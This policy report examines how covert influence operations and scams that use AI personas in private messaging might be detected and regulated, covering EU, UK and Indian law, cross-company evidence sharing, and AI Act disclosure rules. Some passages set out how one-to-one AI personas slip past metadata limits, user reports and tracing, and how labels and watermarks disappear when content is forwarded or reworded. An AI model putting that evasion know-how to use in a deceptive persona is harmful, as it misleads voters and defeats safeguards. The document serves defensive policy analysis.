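The text in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) excludes all communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that WhatsApp and Signal are therefore exempt. Providers that scan must publish how many false positives they find, and a person must confirm newly detected material before the provider reports it.

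The law makes an exception only for fighting child sexual abuse. EU rules on confidential communications still apply to everything else, so a company cannot use the exception to search private chats for covert political persuasion.

The permanent law, which critics call "Chat Control", began as a 2022 European Commission proposal that covered encrypted messages. By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded them, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest from the anoni.net community. At least nine governments wanted providers to be able to search voluntarily for known pictures, new pictures and grooming. The European Parliament insisted that searches target particular users and have a judge's approval, as Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

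Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports on a document leaked on 1 December in which Ireland, then chairing the Council, proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted chats from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on devices. Breyer (2026), a campaigner, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against the plans. Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but they had not settled the main disputes by the beginning of the month. If they fail to agree, the temporary law stays in place.

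In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, issue a "Technology Notice" that requires a service to use approved detection tools. Ofcom's *Consultation: Technology Notices* (2024) explains that the power covers terrorism and child sexual abuse content. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its annual report on notices* records that Ofcom had issued no notices by the time of its annual report for 2025, because the government had not yet set accuracy standards for the tools.

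The UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), published on 4 September, removed that obstacle. Ofcom's *Draft minimum standards of accuracy* had stated that approving a tool would not mean requiring any service to use it. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that notices would end access to end-to-end encrypted messaging in the UK and violate human rights law. Ofcom's consultation drew more than 800 responses, 782 of them through a campaign by the Open Rights Group. Someone who counted identical messages without checking who sent them might have mistaken the campaign for an influence operation.

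Rule 4(2) of India's IT Rules 2021 covers tracing rather than scanning. It lets a court or designated authority order a large messaging service to identify who first sent a message. The order must concern a serious offence, such as one against national security or public order, and the authorities may not issue one if a less intrusive method would work. The service does not have to disclose the message's content.

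WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in 2021, arguing that it cannot know in advance which message an order will concern, so it would have to keep a trace of every message. The rule was still in the regulations in November 2026. If a message comes from abroad, the rule treats the first person who sent it within India as its originator. In a foreign influence operation, that person could be a voter whom a persona had deceived.

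The British and European measures target content that is illegal regardless of who sends it. Most political persuasion is legal, including much of the content in influence operations. "The government has abandoned our town" is a lawful opinion whether a resident or a contractor in another country writes it, and the text alone does not show which one did. India's rule comes closer to covering political speech because "public order" is a broad term, which also makes the rule easier to use against government critics.

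### What an AI persona changes

Most of these tools work best when many people receive the same message, or when somebody becomes suspicious. An AI persona in a one-to-one chat can avoid both:

| Tool | What it depends on | What happens in a one-to-one chat with an AI persona |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Unusual speed or volume | The persona can write at a human pace, but it still has to contact strangers |
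| Reports and franking | A recipient who suspects something | The target may like the persona and never report it |
| Tracing and forwarding limits | People who pass on copies | The model writes a new message for each person, so there may be no copies |
| Tiplines | A doubtful claim that many people receive | The persona may express only opinions and sympathy |
| Donated data | A target who donates the right chat | Researchers usually collect groups, and would need to recognise a single conversation |
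| Device scanning | Known illegal content | Nothing matches the list |

Reports may be rare because targets can come to trust a persona, as participants did in the week-long WhatsApp experiment.

If an operation has 200 accounts and each writes to five strangers a day, together they contact 30,000 people in a month. If a tenth reply, each account has 15 conversations that month, no more than a sociable person might have. A limit designed to stop 100 messages in 15 seconds would not affect these accounts.

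Chats donated by randomly chosen users would probably not reveal them either. If the 30,000 targets live in a country of 30 million voters, one voter in 1,000 has received a message. A study with 1,000 such donors would include one target on average, and that person's chat would look like a conversation with a new friend.

The provider has a better chance of detecting an operation because it can compare accounts. Two hundred accounts that share a few devices, or that register in one batch, are suspicious even if each one behaves normally. Another sign would be an account whose contacts do not know one another. Finding that would require a record of who talks to whom, which WhatsApp says it does not generally keep and Signal does not have. Keeping one would expose every user's relationships in order to find a few operators.

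Making accounts harder to obtain intrudes less on privacy. At the 10% success rate that IntelEye reported for the accounts it bought, an operator would need to buy 2,000 accounts to get 200 that work. Limits on accounts per device and checks on virtual phone numbers raise the price further, whether a person or an AI writes the messages. These measures do not help against hijacked accounts or an operator who already has a real activist's contacts, as in the Iranian exile operation.

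### Help that users choose

Users are the only people outside the operation who can read all of a one-to-one chat, so some services now help them judge it. Meta has tested scam warnings on Messenger, with an optional AI review. When someone outside a user's contacts adds them to an unfamiliar WhatsApp group, WhatsApp shows them information about the group and lets them leave without opening it. Google's Messages app uses on-device processing to look for signs of a scam.

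These designs differ in how much privacy users give up. An AI review on a company's servers takes messages out of the encrypted conversation, so it needs the user's clear agreement. The Partnership for Information and Democracy recommends that AI features in messaging apps always be opt-in and clearly separate from encrypted chats. A check that runs on the phone keeps messages there. It uses much the same technique as client-side scanning, but only the user sees the result, and the user can switch the check off.

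False alarms also do less harm when the warning goes to the user. A provider that wrongly flags 9,999 groups has no easy way to tell which are innocent, but a user warned about a cousin's new number can call the cousin to check. Too many false alarms would still lead people to ignore every warning.

The evidence for these tools comes from fraud, where a stranger's request for a deposit or gift card is a recognisable warning sign. A political persona may ask people only to forward a message, or ask for nothing, so a warning based on requests for money would miss it. A service could instead show facts about the account, such as when it was created or which country its phone number comes from. Users would have reason to question a new account that claims to belong to a neighbour but has a foreign number, whatever its politics.

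Users can also mute, archive and block. Trauthig considers this an advantage of messaging apps over social media, where an algorithm chooses what people see. But Trauthig said that Lebanese journalists who face regular harassment on WhatsApp may spend around two hours a day blocking numbers. They cannot delete the app because they need it for work and family.

The timing of a warning probably matters as much as its content. Someone who has talked to a persona every evening for three months has reasons to ignore one. Information about an unknown sender is likely to be more useful with the first message, when the recipient has no relationship to lose.

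## Sharing evidence between companies

A messaging service could tell people more about an unknown sender if it knew what other companies had learned. An advert platform may have refused the sender's adverts a month earlier, and an AI company may have read the instructions given to the sender's staff. Companies do share such evidence, but mostly about fraud and child abuse and only occasionally about political influence.

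### Who sees what in one funnel

"Date Bait", a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, used an advert platform, an AI company, a messaging app and payment services. OpenAI has published what it saw. The other rows of the table describe what such organisations can normally see, and nobody has reported whether the others involved noticed the scam.

| | What it sees | When | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
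| Advert platform | The "Klub Romantis" adverts, their keywords, the account that paid and everyone who clicked | From the first advert, before any target has replied | Refuse the adverts, remove the accounts, block the link, warn people who clicked |
| AI company | Advert drafts, automated chat, messages pasted in for translation, staff reports with "kill" values | From planning to the last payment, but only while the operators use its models | Ban the accounts, pass on names, links and payment details |
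| Messaging app (Telegram) | Accounts, phone numbers and the text of ordinary chats | From the moment a man follows the tracking link until the scammers block him | Remove the accounts, warn their contacts, give account data to police on a valid order |
| Payment firm | The receiving account, the amounts and the other people who paid | From the first payment | Delay a transfer, freeze the account |
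| Police | Victims' complaints, then records from companies | Usually after the money has gone | Search premises, seize money, make arrests |

OpenAI could read the scammers' estimates of what each man would pay, but it could not confirm any payments. A bank could have confirmed them, but a "hotel deposit" looks like any other transfer. Taylor and Taylor (2026) point out in *Confronting Scams at Scale* that victims have often already fallen for a scam by the time it reaches a bank. They co-founded the Global Signal Exchange, which passes scam evidence between companies.

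Payment firms and the police have much less evidence of a political funnel, because the audience pays nothing and often nobody has committed a crime that a voter could report. The operator's own purchases remain visible. For example, the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank, claimed to be in Israel, but Meta found that the people behind it paid for adverts mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

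Joint action can disrupt several parts of an operation at once. In May 2026, companies and police worked together against scam centres in Southeast Asia. Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and groups. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, froze more than $3 million, Microsoft suspended roughly 20,000 accounts, and SpaceX cut off thousands of the Starlink satellite kits that kept the compounds online. Thai police arrested 63 people. Staff are much harder to replace than accounts, so the arrests may have hurt the syndicates more than one would expect from so few. The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* describes a new task force that will pool intelligence from 196 countries, freeze bank accounts and coordinate raids.

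### Leads that worked

After WhatsApp tipped off OpenAI about the Cambodian network in Poipet, OpenAI could read part of what encryption hid from WhatsApp, because the scammers had used ChatGPT to write and translate their chats. OpenAI banned the accounts and sent further evidence to other companies and the authorities.

Meta passed OpenAI the lead on "No Bell", the Russian operation aimed at Africa. Meta could see Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets. One of them, "Kenya Watchtower", had previously been called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators bought it. OpenAI could see the ChatGPT activity of the person writing the posts, who pasted in a manager's Russian-language corrections and also produced articles for African news sites. The same person asked ChatGPT for prompts to use in Gemini, Google's AI model, so Google probably held further evidence.

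In the Burke Institute case, information from OpenAI led Meta to 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the investigation, which began with AI-written social media posts and led to a website full of copied research. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name.

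The operation had hardly any followers on Facebook and Instagram. But one of the ChatGPT users made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, France, the United States, Poland and Türkiye. OpenAI found that the operation's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Neither company reports that Telegram removed the channels.

Leads can also come from outside the technology industry. The email addresses that led Meta to the West African network aimed at the diaspora came from the National Elder Fraud Coordination Center in the United States. The addresses tied the network's accounts to fraud elsewhere, so Meta could remove the accounts while they were still approaching targets.

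All four cases are successes that companies chose to publish. The companies didn't report how many leads failed or pointed to the wrong people, so the success rate is unknown.

### From single leads to regular exchange

Investigators who know each other can email leads, but only if someone remembers to. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven other companies signed a voluntary accord against online fraud. Nathaniel Gleicher, Meta's head of counter-fraud, said that companies used to share information during particular investigations and would now do so regularly (iPhone in Canada, *Google Signs Global Pact to Combat Online Scams*, 2026).

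Meta already had such an arrangement with banks, which can send it evidence directly through its Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange (FIRE). The program expanded to the UK in October 2024, beginning with NatWest and Metro Bank, according to The Paypers' *Meta teams up with UK banks to mitigate scams* (2024). By then, this work with banks had helped Meta remove about 20,000 accounts behind a concert-ticket scam, according to National Technology News' *Meta expands fraud prevention programme in the UK*.

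Another FIRE lead exposed a funnel much like "Date Bait". Meta removed more than 15,000 accounts and other assets that posed as Japanese women, looked for men over 40, and moved them to Messenger or to LINE, a messaging app. In a third case, a partner sent Meta an initial set of advertising accounts targeting older Americans who wanted government benefits. Meta traced them to a network of over 10,000 assets, blocked the scam websites, and sent their addresses back to its partners.

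Every exchange in FIRE involves Meta, whereas the Global Signal Exchange, a non-profit that opened in January 2025, connects many organisations with one another. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange* (2025), Raul Burgos of Meta called it the first such scheme to work across both industries and borders. Members must pass an accreditation check, and they decide what to share and with whom. The Global Signal Exchange's size is uncertain, since Taylor and Taylor mention more than 50 data sources in one answer and more than 90 in another.

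In the exchange's best-known case, Google used 87 email addresses and four web addresses from the UK's National Crime Agency to find a cluster of Gmail accounts that belonged to a West African criminal network. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *NCA data disrupts 50,000 fraud accounts in Google tool* that this led to the disruption of nearly 50,000 accounts and more than 5,000 fake websites. Google had not connected the accounts to this network before it received the addresses, and police could not have found the links between them without Google's records.

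The Global Signal Exchange carries web addresses, domains, IP addresses and email addresses, according to SecurityBrief UK. In September 2026 it agreed to combine them with phone-number data from XConnect, a telecoms company (Somos, *XConnect and Global Signal Exchange partner to tackle multi-service scams*, 2026). Phone numbers are particularly useful for private channels because WhatsApp accounts depend on them.

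The main standing channel for sharing evidence of influence operations is public. Meta posts threat indicators from the networks it removes, such as domains and account names, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also archives the networks' public posts for researchers it has vetted. A small company, a journalist or Telegram could use the public list without joining anything.

Publication is slow, though. Meta's March 2026 report covered influence networks it had removed between October and December, two to five months earlier. In that time, an operation that kept posting on other services could move another 1,000 to 2,500 people into its channel, at the invented rate of 500 recruits a month. Publishing sooner would tell operators which of their accounts investigators had found, a problem companies can avoid by sending each other leads privately.

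### Lessons from terrorism and child safety

Technology companies already share evidence of terrorist content. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members share hashes of images and videos, digital fingerprints that on-device scanning also uses. If one company adds the hash of an execution video, the others can find copies without receiving the video.

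Fingerprints miss any new content an influence operation creates, as they do in on-device scanning. GIFCT also had an outside definition to start from, because it first covered groups on the United Nations sanctions list, but no comparable list of political manipulators exists. Even with the UN list, civil-liberties groups have objected that outsiders cannot inspect GIFCT's database.

Lantern, a child-safety scheme, is a closer model because its members also exchange evidence about accounts. The Tech Coalition, the industry group that runs Lantern, reports 28 technology companies and three financial institutions as members in its *Lantern transparency report 2025*. They shared 983,602 items in 2025, mostly web addresses and hashes, and only 6,941 of them concerned accounts.

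In one case, Meta shared evidence about a man who was distributing abuse material and trying to pay for meetings with children. Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, then found 18 linked accounts that it would have struggled to recognise from the payments alone. Microsoft found several Xbox accounts, and police made several arrests.

Lantern's members reported acting against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content in 2025 because of shared evidence. The Tech Coalition considers these figures a minimum, since reporting is voluntary and 26 companies took part. They are good evidence that the exchange finds things companies had missed, but they don't measure how often it leads a company to the wrong person.

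### What a working scheme needs

A scheme for influence operations would need common fields, so that a company receiving an account name also learns how much weight to give it. A useful record might look like this:

| Field | Invented example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator and type | Invitation link to a Telegram channel | Searching for the wrong thing |
| What it did | Five fake profiles advertised it | Treating a bystander who shared the link as an operator |
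| Source of the evidence | The sender's own device records | Two companies citing each other as confirmation |
| Confidence | Probable | Banning somebody on a guess |
| Possible victim | The operators may have stolen the account | Punishing its real owner |
| Last seen and expiry | 9 April, expires 9 July | Blocking the next owner of a phone number |
| Permitted recipients | One named company | Spreading an accusation that turns out to be false |

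STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cybersecurity threats, already has fields for a confidence score from 0 to 100, when an indicator expires and whether it has been withdrawn. Lantern's members must attach at least one label from a shared list to everything they upload.

The standard of evidence matters more when many companies rely on the same record. Suppose a company shares 1,000 account names and 50 of them belong to innocent people. If ten services ban every name automatically, each of those 50 people could lose ten accounts. If each service reviews the names first and its reviewers wrongly confirm one in ten of the innocent people, about five of them would lose their account on each service. Lantern requires a person to review evidence before uploading it, and every recipient must find a violation of its own rules before acting.

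The possible-victim field would have helped in the Burke Institute case. The institute's website put a photo of Kate Howell, a food scientist, beside an article on migration that she had not written. It also listed Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, as an expert. She told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no connection with the institute (*OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026). A company that shared every name on the site as a suspect would have accused people whose reputations the site was exploiting.

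Sharing evidence quickly leaves less time for these checks. Five Lantern members connected their software directly to the database, 22 used its web interface, and the other four had not finished joining. Members could share a weak lead immediately as a reason to investigate, and wait for stronger evidence before calling it grounds for a ban.

Evidence also becomes outdated. US phone companies may give a disconnected number to a new customer after 45 days, so a blocklist without dates will eventually block someone with no connection to the operation. Old records can waste investigators' time by leading them to accounts that a company has already removed, so the Tech Coalition wants its members to concentrate on recent events.

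Mistakes in Lantern are hard to correct because a company can delete only what it uploaded. If it finds a mistake in another company's record, it has to persuade that company to remove it. Companies deleted 44,210 items from Lantern in 2025, but the Tech Coalition does not separate errors from items that had reached the end of their retention period. Companies should also tell a banned user when the decision began with another company's evidence. Otherwise, someone who wins an appeal on one service won't know why the others have banned them too.

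On the Oxford Information Labs website, Lucien Taylor lists a feedback loop among the things earlier threat sharing lacked. With a feedback loop, the sender learns whether a lead was right, and the people running a sharing scheme could use the same information to work out its error rate.

An outside auditor could estimate the error rate in shared records with little work. If the auditor checked 400 randomly chosen records and found 20 wrong, the true rate would probably be within about two percentage points of 5%. The Tech Coalition has commissioned human rights reviews of Lantern from the consultancy BSR, and 30 of its 31 members completed the annual compliance check. These reviews assess the scheme's rules, but checking the accuracy of the evidence would require sampling the records.

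### Legal and political objections

Privacy law restricts what companies can share. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a phone number or an account name can be personal data, which a company needs a legal ground to share. The regulation accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but it gives extra protection to data that reveals political opinions, which could easily include a list of accounts suspected of spreading pro-Russian views. US law generally forbids messaging providers to disclose the text of private messages without consent or a legal order, but it lets them give other companies basic account details.

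Companies can reduce the problem by sharing domains and invitation links first, which identify fewer people. Taylor and Taylor suggest that banks nervous about sharing begin with scam web addresses. Lantern requires sharing to be necessary, proportionate and consistent with privacy policies that users can read. When the suspected abuser is a child, it limits the evidence to the company directly concerned. Evidence about domestic activists would merit similar treatment.

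Sharing evidence raises competition law concerns because competing companies would be exchanging lists of people to exclude. The usual answer is that they should share facts and decide separately whether to act, as Lantern's members do. The *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026) seeks more certainty, calling on governments to resolve conflicts between privacy, competition and anti-fraud rules and to protect companies that act in good faith from lawsuits. Such protection would encourage sharing but weaken the legal position of anyone who lost accounts because of a careless record. It would be easier to justify if it applied only to companies that check evidence and correct mistakes.

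Government involvement provokes the strongest free-speech objections. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued US officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. In July 2023 a judge restricted officials' contact with platforms, and Meta said later that year that federal agencies had stopped sending it leads on foreign election interference. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown that the officials had caused platforms to remove their posts or were likely to do so again. The court therefore did not decide when a government tip becomes coercion.

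The US government then dismantled much of its own side of the exchange. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had given platforms leads on foreign accounts. In April, the State Department closed its office on foreign information manipulation, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused of censoring Americans. The government evidently still accepts exchanging account names to fight fraud, since US agencies have continued to work with companies on it and the Justice Department helped lead the joint operation of May 2026.

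Companies can share evidence without governments, as Meta and OpenAI did on "No Bell" and the Burke Institute, but they lose knowledge of the sponsor, which intelligence agencies are better placed to obtain. If governments do send tips, the public needs to know how platforms treat them. The European Union has a similar problem because platforms there must give priority to reports of illegal content from organisations called "trusted flaggers", some of which have links to governments. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI urges European Commission to strengthen safeguards against government misuse* recommends that these organisations disclose those links, and that platforms' acceptance and rejection rates for their reports be published separately from the rates for other reports.

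Governments may also want the shared evidence. BSR advised the Tech Coalition to admit only companies with a sound process for handling government requests. A database of suspected political operators would tempt governments more than one of child abusers, because it would list some of their critics.

### Disagreement about manipulation

Companies define political manipulation differently. Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour applies only to networks, while OpenAI's definition of a covert influence operation could also cover a lone paid writer with a hidden sponsor.

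Two companies that investigate the same operation can reach different conclusions. Meta describes the Burke Institute as a think tank that the Russian operators invented. OpenAI is more cautious because a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI can't tell how these people, the institute and the operators are connected. The institute says it is genuine and argues that other people's use of its publications doesn't prove it cooperated with them.

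Sharing facts avoids some of this disagreement. A company can test and use a claim such as "These seven accounts used the same device" whatever its definition, whereas accepting "This is a Russian operation" means trusting somebody else's judgement. The disagreement returns when the company has to decide what to do, but by then it has evidence of its own.

### Companies that stay outside

Operators can move to whichever company shares the least evidence. Taylor and Taylor say that hosting companies, domain registrars and telecoms firms have been slow to join sharing efforts. BSR warns that child abusers may gravitate to smaller platforms with fewer investigators, and suggests that shared evidence could help those platforms decide what to examine first. But companies that join need staff to check the evidence.

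*Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists the eleven signatories of the March 2026 accord, which do not include Telegram, X, TikTok, Signal or Discord. The accord covers only schemes to take money or personal information, so it does not apply to campaigns to influence votes. Its closest political counterpart, which technology companies signed in Munich in February 2024, covered deceptive AI content in that year's elections.

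Telegram cooperates on serious crime, as it did with Europol against Islamic State. In December 2024 it joined the Internet Watch Foundation, which supplies digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Neither arrangement obliges Telegram to act against covert political persuasion.

Other companies can partly make up for one that doesn't take part. Facebook can block a channel's invitation link, and OpenAI can stop generating the channel's posts. But for people already in the Burke Institute's channels, the useful step would be a notice there identifying who appears to run them, and only Telegram could post one.

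## Legal duties and disclosure rules

Whether Telegram must act on the Burke Institute's channels depends largely on whether the law treats a channel as public. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online services, puts its heaviest duties on "very large online platforms", which reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. Its definition of an online platform leaves out private messaging, so regulators have to decide which parts of a messaging app are public.

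### WhatsApp Channels and the 45 million threshold

The European Commission designated WhatsApp as a Very Large Online Platform on 26 January 2026. Its announcement, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), bases the decision on Channels, the app's broadcast feature. Channels averaged 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025, about 15% above the threshold for designation, according to Foo and Rasmussen's *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026). The designation does not cover private messages and calls.

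Meta had until mid-May 2026 to meet the additional duties. It must assess and reduce the risks that Channels creates, including electoral manipulation. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) lists the other duties of very large platforms: independent audits, a choice of recommender systems, public advert archives and data access for researchers. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

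The risk assessment matters most for influence operations because most covert persuasion is lawful, so a company cannot rely on reports of illegal posts to find it. If someone set up a channel in the EU like the Mexican one that impersonated *Animal Político*, Meta would have to consider how its verification process had let the impostor through. If the channel's owners then wrote privately to a follower, the extra duties would not cover the conversation.

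Invite links blur the boundary between public and private communication. The DSA's introductory text treats a group as public if it admits newcomers without anyone choosing whom to let in. A WhatsApp group with its link on a public web page seems to meet that test, although WhatsApp cannot read its messages. The Commission's announcement mentions only WhatsApp Channels.

When the Partnership for Information and Democracy reported in March 2026, the European Commission was still assessing whether Telegram had enough users to fall under the Digital Services Act's stricter rules for large platforms, and Telegram disputed that it did. Telegram was not among the services named in the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, published on 31 August. Smaller platforms still have to handle reports of illegal content and publish transparency reports,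 but they don't have to assess whether their channels help anyone manipulate an election. Belgium's regulator oversees Telegram's compliance. The Burke Institute's Telegram channels, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, would be covered by weaker rules than WhatsApp channels of the same size.

A threshold based on the size of the whole service makes sense for costly duties such as annual audits, but it fits influence operations poorly. Someone running an operation needs a service with the right audience, and 20,000 followers are as useful on a platform with 40 million users as on one with 50 million.

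The EU's voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation covers messaging apps, but of the services the Partnership examined, only Meta's had signed up to the code's messaging commitment.

### The United Kingdom's foreign-interference duty

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers private messaging as well as public posts. Messaging apps and social media platforms both count as "user-to-user" services, so a messaging app must assess the risk that people will use it for certain crimes, including foreign interference, an offence under the National Security Act 2023.

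That offence fits the definition of an influence operation unusually well. It covers deception about a person's identity or purpose that is meant to manipulate how people take part in politics, if the deceiver acts for a foreign power or intends to benefit one. Prosecutors don't have to show that the message was false, so a contractor who posed as a British pensioner and sent only accurate news could still commit the offence.

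Companies will find the foreign interference offence hard to apply, because a messaging service can sometimes tell that 40 accounts share a phone but rarely knows who pays the person using it. The offence would not cover a domestic party that hires people to pose as undecided voters.

Zuegel and Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) write in *Disinformation on Private Messaging Platforms Requires New Regulatory Approach* that the Act leaves it unclear how encrypted services should meet this duty. Ofcom's codes of practice cannot recommend software that analyses private messages, and its separate power to issue notices covers only terrorism and child abuse. For foreign interference, an encrypted service is left with measures such as user reports and limits on new accounts.

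### Regulating features instead of apps

Zuegel works for the Forum on Information and Democracy, a non-profit that drafted the Partnership's March report. The report's main proposal is to attach legal duties to particular features, so a searchable channel would carry more duties than a family chat in the same app. Regulators would consider how many people can see the content, whether strangers can find it, whether end-to-end encryption protects it, who controls access, and how easily people can pass it on.

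The UK already uses part of this method. To decide whether a message is public or private, its Online Safety Act considers the number of people who can read it, any restrictions on access and the ease of forwarding. The five criteria give clear answers for some spaces and not for others:

| Criterion | WhatsApp channel in the directory | WhatsApp group with its invite link on a website | WhatsApp chat with a persona |
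|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Unlimited | Up to 1,024 | Two people |
| Discoverability | Anyone can search for it | Anyone who sees the link can find it | None |
| End-to-end encryption | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access | Open | Open until an administrator revokes the link | Closed |
| Forwarding | Easy | Easy | Easy |

The group is public by audience and access but private by encryption. The Forum's report gives no weights or cut-off numbers for settling such cases, and its recommendations are not the official views of the Partnership's member states. But the report says that duties to search for content should never apply to end-to-end encrypted spaces, so encryption would rule out scanning this group, whatever the other criteria suggested.

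If encrypted features carry fewer legal duties, companies have an incentive to encrypt their largest groups to escape regulation. The Forum asks companies to separate private messaging from broadcasting, possibly into different apps, as Olaizola Rosenblat proposed. Companies can refuse, but a law requiring the split would also affect activists who need large encrypted groups.

A more serious objection is that none of the proposal's five criteria counts chats by operator, even though a single operator can use AI personas to run thousands of chats at once. The proposal ranks one-to-one chats as low risk because each reaches one person. Zuegel and Olaizola Rosenblat are right that one private chat poses less risk to society than a searchable channel, but the comparison changes at that scale. In the earlier example, 200 accounts contacted 30,000 people in a month, more than follow most of the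 Burke Institute's channels.

Even with these gaps, the proposal improves on classifying a whole app as public or private. It would cover Telegram's channels but not its users' private conversations, and influence operations gather an audience most visibly in broadcast channels.

### Who has to disclose what

A disclosure rule is a duty to tell people that they face an AI system, AI-made content or a paid political message. The main rules in the EU and the United States fall on different people:

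| Rule | Who must disclose | What they must disclose, and to whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider of a chatbot or AI agent | That it is an AI, to anyone who talks to it | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | The provider of a system that generates content | A hidden mark, to anyone with a detection tool | The same |
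| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals who use AI | A label on deepfakes and some AI-written text, to the audience | The same |
| EU regulation on political advertising | Sponsors, and firms that prepare or publish adverts | Who paid and for which election, to everyone who sees the advert | 6% of annual income, budget or turnover |
| California's bot law | A person who uses a bot to deceive | That the account is a bot, to the person in California it contacts | No penalty of its own; general law allows $2,500 per violation |
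| State laws on AI in election material | Usually the campaign or advertiser | That AI made or altered the material, to viewers | Varies from civil fines to criminal charges |

Only the EU's political advertising regulation is designed to reveal the sponsor. The other rules mostly reveal that a tool was used, and people can use the same tool honestly or deceptively.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

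Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but kept this date. The only extension gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking generated content. Chatbot providers had to ensure from August that users were told they were dealing with an AI.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 50 of the EU AI Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. They list bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. An AI agent must also disclose the person on whose behalf it acts, which would expose the sponsor of any operation that complied.

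One clear notice at the start is usually enough to disclose that a system is AI, but an ambiguous word such as "assistant" or a sentence buried in the terms of use is not. The system also has to answer truthfully if someone asks what it is. The Commission expects reminders where people may become emotionally attached, as they do to AI companions, and a persona that befriends a voter for three months creates the same risk.

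The rule exempts AI-written messages that a person properly reviews and sends. If "Date Bait" had targeted Germans, its chatbot receptionist and automated Telegram accounts would have had to disclose that they were AI, but a worker who read ChatGPT's drafts and pasted them into Telegram would not have had to disclose the AI's role. The rule also exempts automated translation tools, so it would hardly have affected the "Wrong Number" scammers, who used AI mainly to translate.

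To prevent abuse of the disclosure exemption, the Commission does not count the mere possibility that a human could step in, so an operator can't avoid disclosure by having an employee watch a thousand automated chats. It is much less clear whether the exemption applies if that employee glances at each message and clicks "send". Showing how carefully staff had read the drafts would require records from inside the operation.

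Anyone who uses an AI system professionally must label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about politics, health or other public matters, unless a person has checked its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Private correspondence and text sent to a small, closed group on a messaging app do not count as published. The rule therefore applies to an operation's Telegram channel and fake news site, but not to the private conversations that follow.

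Deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic, must carry a label even if a human has reviewed them. People who make them in a purely personal capacity are exempt. For example, a supporter who makes and posts one for fun does not have to label it, but a paid contractor does.

On paper, the article also binds foreign operators who direct AI content at people in the EU, and those who use free, open-source systems. However, the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a system into service under their own name or trademark, so a court might have to decide whether someone running an open model behind false identities fits the definition.

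The penalties are also smaller than they look for the firms that usually do this work. Large companies face whichever maximum is higher, but small and medium-sized firms face whichever is lower. A marketing agency with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, which might be less than a government pays it for a campaign.

### How labels and marks disappear

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply with the marking and labelling rules. No single technique works well enough alone, so AI providers that follow the code should combine a watermark hidden in the content with digitally signed metadata, which travels with a file and records its origin. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the watermark should survive ordinary handling such as a screenshot. Social media platforms are only encouraged to keep the metadata.

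A message may pass through several apps on its way from a public post to a private chat, and each kind of mark fails at a different point:

| What someone does | Visible label | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards an image | Stays if it is part of the image, disappears if the platform showed it beside the post | Disappears if the app removes it when compressing the image | Usually stays |
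| Takes a screenshot | The same, unless the person crops it out | Disappears | Should stay |
| Retypes a text word for word | Disappears unless the person copies it too | Disappears | Stays if the text is long enough |
| Translates or rewords a text | Disappears | Disappears | Probably disappears |

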